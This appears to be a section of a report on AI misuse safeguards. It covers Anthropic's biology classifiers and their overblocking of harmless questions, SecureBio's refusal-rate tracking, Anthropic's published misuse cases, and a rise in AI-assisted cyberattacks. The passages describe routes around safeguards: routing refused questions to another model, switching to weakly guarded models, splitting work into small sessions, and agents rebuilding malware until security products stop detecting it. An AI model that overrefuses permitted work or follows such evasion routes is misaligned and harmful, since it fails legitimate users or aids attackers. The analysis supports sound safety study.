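A company can strengthen a safeguard argument by blocking more requests, but this also makes the model less useful to legitimate users. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to the less capable Opus 5, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

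Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms but wanted people in other fields to have the model. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the classifiers and some sessions stopped mid-task, and the overblocking became a running joke.

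In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work.

It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore couldn't yet use it for their work. The company gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A researcher doing similar work today would ask about toxicology and molecular design, so those questions would go to Opus 5.

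If the new classifier catches everything dangerous that the old one did, at least 85% of the original fallbacks were false alarms. Most of the remaining 15% probably were too, because dangerous requests are rare. But the 85% figure doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still generally flag harmful content and research that could be used for harm, which is weaker evidence than a measured miss rate.

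The fallback also relies on an inability argument about the second model. Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer on the grounds that it can't help an attacker as much as Fable 5 can. As Opus models improve, this argument will weaken as the original one did, and Anthropic will have to choose a less capable fallback model or refuse outright.

### Safeguards that change after release

A system card describes a model's safeguards around the time of its release, but the developer can change them afterward. SecureBio has started rerunning its BioTIER benchmark on released models to track such changes. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts in three groups: topics that a model should refuse to discuss with anyone, risky topics that it should discuss only with verified researchers, and harmless topics that it should discuss with everyone.

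| Model | Period | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Between two runs for the original BioTIER paper | Rose from 46% to 74% | Roughly steady |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November 2026 | Fell from 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly, to nearly all |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November 2026 | Steady at about 99% | Rose from 37.3% to 56.7% |

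All three changes seem to come from classifiers around the model. For example, Gemini generated its own refusals in the first run, but a separate blocking system produced almost all of them in the second. Most of the other models SecureBio tracks have been steady so far.

Between October and November, the share of risky prompts that Grok didn't refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20%, so a safety case that cited the October figure would have been out of date within a month. An inability argument can also go out of date as people learn to get more capability out of a model, but the developer can't make it valid again by adjusting a classifier's settings.

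Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. Within a week, the model was answering about 50% more harmless questions than at release while refusing almost every risky one, although it still failed to answer more than 40% of the harmless questions. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce false alarms without an obvious loss of protection.

BioTIER measures how a model responds to a fixed set of questions, so a steady score doesn't show that the model would resist a determined attacker. SecureBio tests the service that customers use, so it would not have noticed that Anthropic's contractors had a version without classifiers.

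### Biological research that Anthropic found suspicious

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes real users whom the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, whereas benchmarks and bounty programmes use invented attackers. It includes five biological cases, which Anthropic believes are the first that any company has published about its own platform. All the misuse in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which concerned copying a model's abilities, not weapons.

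The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus at a military research institute to study how the virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers had arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with the results of the same research.

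In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers block such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which have weaker safeguards. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical, because these models can't do expert-level biology. It was relying on that inability to limit the harm they could do.

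The third case involved a service that resold access to more than a dozen customers. One customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Opus 5 also answers the biology questions that Fable 5 passes on.

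In the last two cases, one researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones, saying the goal was to find painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. The classifiers let most of this through by design, because Anthropic built them to stop novices from making known weapons.

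### Why intent stayed unsettled

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. Someone who wants to weaken a virus may need to know about the same genes as someone who wants to strengthen it. Using a false identity or hiding a toxin's name is suspicious, but a scientist in a country without legal access to Claude has to hide something to use it. The scientists might not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

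Anthropic concluded that no classifier can both permit the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, because classifiers can't reliably identify what an expert intends. The company wants to offer its most advanced biology abilities only to verified users. Much of the protection against misuse would then come from vetting instead of classifiers. On the feedback platforms, vendors' vetting was the only safeguard keeping attackers from an unfiltered model, and Anthropic admitted that this vetting often wasn't good enough.

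The cases Anthropic reported are also a poor match for the threat models in published safety cases. Clymer and colleagues considered novices with less than $30,000, whereas the users Anthropic described were working scientists, some with state funding and access to laboratories. That doesn't mean novices pose less of a threat, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and had searched for users linked to certain states. One search covering 30 days found about 35 research projects associated with institutions linked to those states, and most of the projects were ordinary civilian science.

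*People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a commentary from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them. It describes it as encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity. But a report on detected misuse leaves out any misuse that went undetected. Five cases could mean that Anthropic caught all five that occurred, or that it caught 1% of 500. On the feedback platforms, the count of flagged conversations would have been zero for eleven months no matter what people asked.

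Detection is especially difficult when a user divides a project into pieces that look innocent. In one case of malware development, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. A company has to keep conversations for a while to see the whole pattern, but the chikungunya platform used a service that didn't store them. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, which some customers with strict privacy rules may not accept.

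Anthropic also cannot count the people its safeguards deterred. Someone who expected to be caught and never opened an account leaves no record, and someone who gave up after one refusal looks much like a student who lost interest. The chikungunya platform shows a third possibility, in which the safeguard works but the user gets an answer from another company. Anthropic would count that as a success, though the total risk might be unchanged.

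Finally, there is no control group. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution and probably had colleagues, journals and samples of the virus, so the project might have gone ahead at nearly the same pace without Claude. An hour is very little time for a grant application, but a competent virologist could have written one without Claude. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models for work with dangerous applications, not as evidence that Claude has brought a biological attack closer.

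### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks leave more evidence because their victims may report them even if the AI developer never noticed them. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors using software that runs AI models as hacking agents. Security professionals originally built such software to test defences.

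Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had written in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping software companies find vulnerabilities in record numbers, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. This statement and the later one may concern different things, since the November attacks used familiar weaknesses and not the newly discovered ones. The agency may also have taken time to recognise a trend that had begun in September. Either way, if a developer had cited the absence of reported attacks in early November as evidence of safety, that evidence would have been out of date within three weeks.

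The NCSC stressed that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that the tools did not give them any capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The attackers gained speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on skill, saying that individuals in its cases ran campaigns against many victims that would have needed a team of skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents watch for security products that detected its malware and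 then rebuild the malware until they no longer detected it, though people still chose the targets.

The two accounts are compatible if AI mainly supplies labour. A lone attacker who can run a hundred ordinary intrusions at once can do the work of a criminal gang using only techniques the gang already had. Goemans and colleagues set this possibility aside in their template, and OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't cover it either. A model could stay well below Critical and still contribute to the rise the NCSC observed.

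These records have no control group either. Some of the attackers would have attacked someone even without AI, and part of the increase may reflect victims and investigators getting better at spotting AI's involvement. But there was a limit to what any one developer's safeguards could have done. According to the NCSC, some attackers bought access from illegal resellers, whom a developer can at least try to find and ban, while others ran cheap open-weight models, which no developer can monitor.
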